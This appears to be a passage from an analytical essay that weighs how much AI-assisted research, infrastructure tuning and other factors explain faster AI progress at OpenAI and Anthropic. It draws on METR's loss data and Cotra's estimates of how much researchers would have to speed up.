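Broader capability scores also show no break in trend matching the one in OpenAI's loss. In a lightly reviewed note on 5 December, METR researchers hypothesized that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which affects their test scores but not their loss (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

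### Other reasons why loss could fall faster

The loss data show how good each model was, but not who or what improved it. At least three possible explanations for the improvement don't involve help from AI.

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), another LessWrong post, argues that the company had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, and that when it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, then use chips it already had for several larger training runs in quick succession. The old rate of progress would then be unusually low and the new one unusually high, so neither would be a good guide to 2027. gw is not certain of this, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat. The timing fits well, since the break in METR's graph falls within about a month of the resulting model.

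The sample could also matter because it contains only OpenAI's code, and a model trained on more or better code would improve on it faster than on other text. It is hard to check for this effect because Kaplan's and Pachocki's curves come from different companies and can't easily be compared.

Finally, a change of method can speed up progress by itself. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability began to rise faster around the time reasoning models arrived, when developers started using more reinforcement learning and letting models work longer on each answer. The fourth measure, based on a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The first reasoning models appeared in 2024, within METR's earlier period for Anthropic, so they can't explain the later doubling. But AI progress did accelerate around the time they arrived, before AI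 did much of the research.

Anthropic's acceleration is much smaller than OpenAI's, but it is better evidence of automation because METR could look at the likely causes inside Anthropic and had only the curve for OpenAI.

### How much faster would researchers have to work?

Cotra concludes that if AI help doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast.

AI progress comes from growth in training compute and better software. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three to double the yearly total to four, so it must improve three times as fast as before. If compute used to contribute only half as much as software, software must improve 2.5 times as fast.

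Software progress needs both researchers and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, which makes software progress proportional to the square root of each. With the same chips, tripling the rate of software progress would require researchers to work nine times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the range at four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

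Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure, but such reports are weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it criticized the company's staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that people find it hard to judge their own speedup accurately.

Other estimates are much lower. Earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* put the engineering speedup at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6x, up from 1.4x at the start of the year. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree about the assumptions,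 and AI-written code may well be longer than it needs to be.

By Cotra's method, a 1.6x speedup for researchers would make overall progress only about 13% faster. Either researchers' speedup has risen far above 1.6x since the estimate, or something besides faster researchers contributed to the doubling.

### How much could come from infrastructure tuning?

Tuning like AlphaEvolve's saves chip time and frees engineers for other work. Cotra's method can be used to estimate roughly how much this adds to research. The table is based on the assumption that compute and software previously contributed equally to progress.

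| Hypothetical change | Pace of software progress | Pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Every experiment needs 1% less chip time | 1.005 times | 1.0025 times |
| AI takes over tuning that filled 5% of researchers' time | 1.03 times | 1.01 times |
| Every experiment needs 20% less chip time | 1.12 times | 1.06 times |
| Researchers do everything 1.6 times as fast | 1.26 times | 1.13 times |
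| Researchers do everything 9 times as fast | 3 times | 2 times |

Larger training runs also raise scores. dprkay's reading of METR's graph is that Anthropic's scores now rise by about 29 points a year, which implies that they rose by about 15 a year before the acceleration and gain an extra 14 a year now. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of compute adds 4.5 points, so a 20% saving in all training would add about 1.4 points once. Together with the extra experiments, this would account for about 2.4 of the 14 extra points, or a sixth.

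Google reported a 1% saving for Gemini's training, so a 20% saving across all training and experiments would be 20 times as large. A 1% saving would contribute about 0.1 points, less than 1% of an acceleration as large as Anthropic's. These figures combine one company's scores with another's savings, so they are only order-of-magnitude estimates, but no plausible correction would make a 1% saving account for a large share of such an acceleration.

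New training ideas can improve efficiency much more than faster kernels can. Greenblatt estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows three- to fourfold a year, which roughly matches three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. At that rate, a 1% saving equals about three days of ordinary progress. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic says its training methods matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the arithmetic. Faster kernels can't produce such a result, because they do the same arithmetic in less time.

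The same distinction matters for METR's finding, which ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause. If METR counted training compute in arithmetic operations, as developers usually do, faster kernels at Anthropic would have shown up as faster growth in compute, so the finding would rule them out too.

There is still a reasonable case for a larger share. AI can't yet do the most important parts of model training alone, so much of its contribution must come from supporting work, and infrastructure is the easiest supporting work to test automatically. Reinforcement learning also depends heavily on inference, since the model must generate many attempts to learn from. Lower serving costs, like the 20% cut OpenAI reported, could therefore allow more training as well as cheaper service. And if gw is right that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled, better infrastructure may have helped restart it.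 In that case, its value would be much greater than the percentage of chip time saved would suggest.

The smaller share seems more likely. Supporting work also includes writing code for experiments, finding bugs and analyzing results, and general coding agents help with all of these. They now tune kernels too, so even the gains from infrastructure don't all come from evolutionary search. At a guess, tuning accounts for well under a fifth of the acceleration at a company like Anthropic, and AlphaEvolve's published results would account for a small fraction of that.

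### What would settle it, and what about Google?

Google's published results for AlphaEvolve describe savings in particular components. Amin Vahdat has said that Gemini helps design the hardware for its successors, which shows that Google uses AI in this work but not how much sooner the hardware or the models arrive. METR's 1.4 estimate pools models from many developers, so it gives no separate rate for Gemini. Google has many of the same tools as Anthropic and OpenAI and may well be accelerating too, but evidence from those companies can't establish that it is.

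A useful test would compare old and new training methods on old and new infrastructure. Suppose Google trained a small Gemini model to the same loss in four ways:

| | 2025 infrastructure software | 2026 infrastructure software |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 training method | 100 days | 80 days |
| 2026 training method | 30 days | 24 days |

With these invented numbers, better infrastructure makes training 1.25 times as fast and better methods make it 3.3 times as fast. Infrastructure would account for about 16% of the total improvement on a logarithmic scale. The comparison would require all four runs to use the same chips, plus a few larger runs to check that the methods still work at full size.

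This would separate tuning from training ideas, but an AI agent may have contributed to either. To measure the agents' contribution, a company could give randomly chosen teams its newest agents a few months before the others and count the improvements each group gets into the next model. Staff surveys and counts of merged code can't replace such a trial. Anthropic could provide part of the answer without a new experiment by releasing the estimates of algorithmic progress it redacted from METR's assessment, perhaps after a delay long enough to make them useless to competitors.
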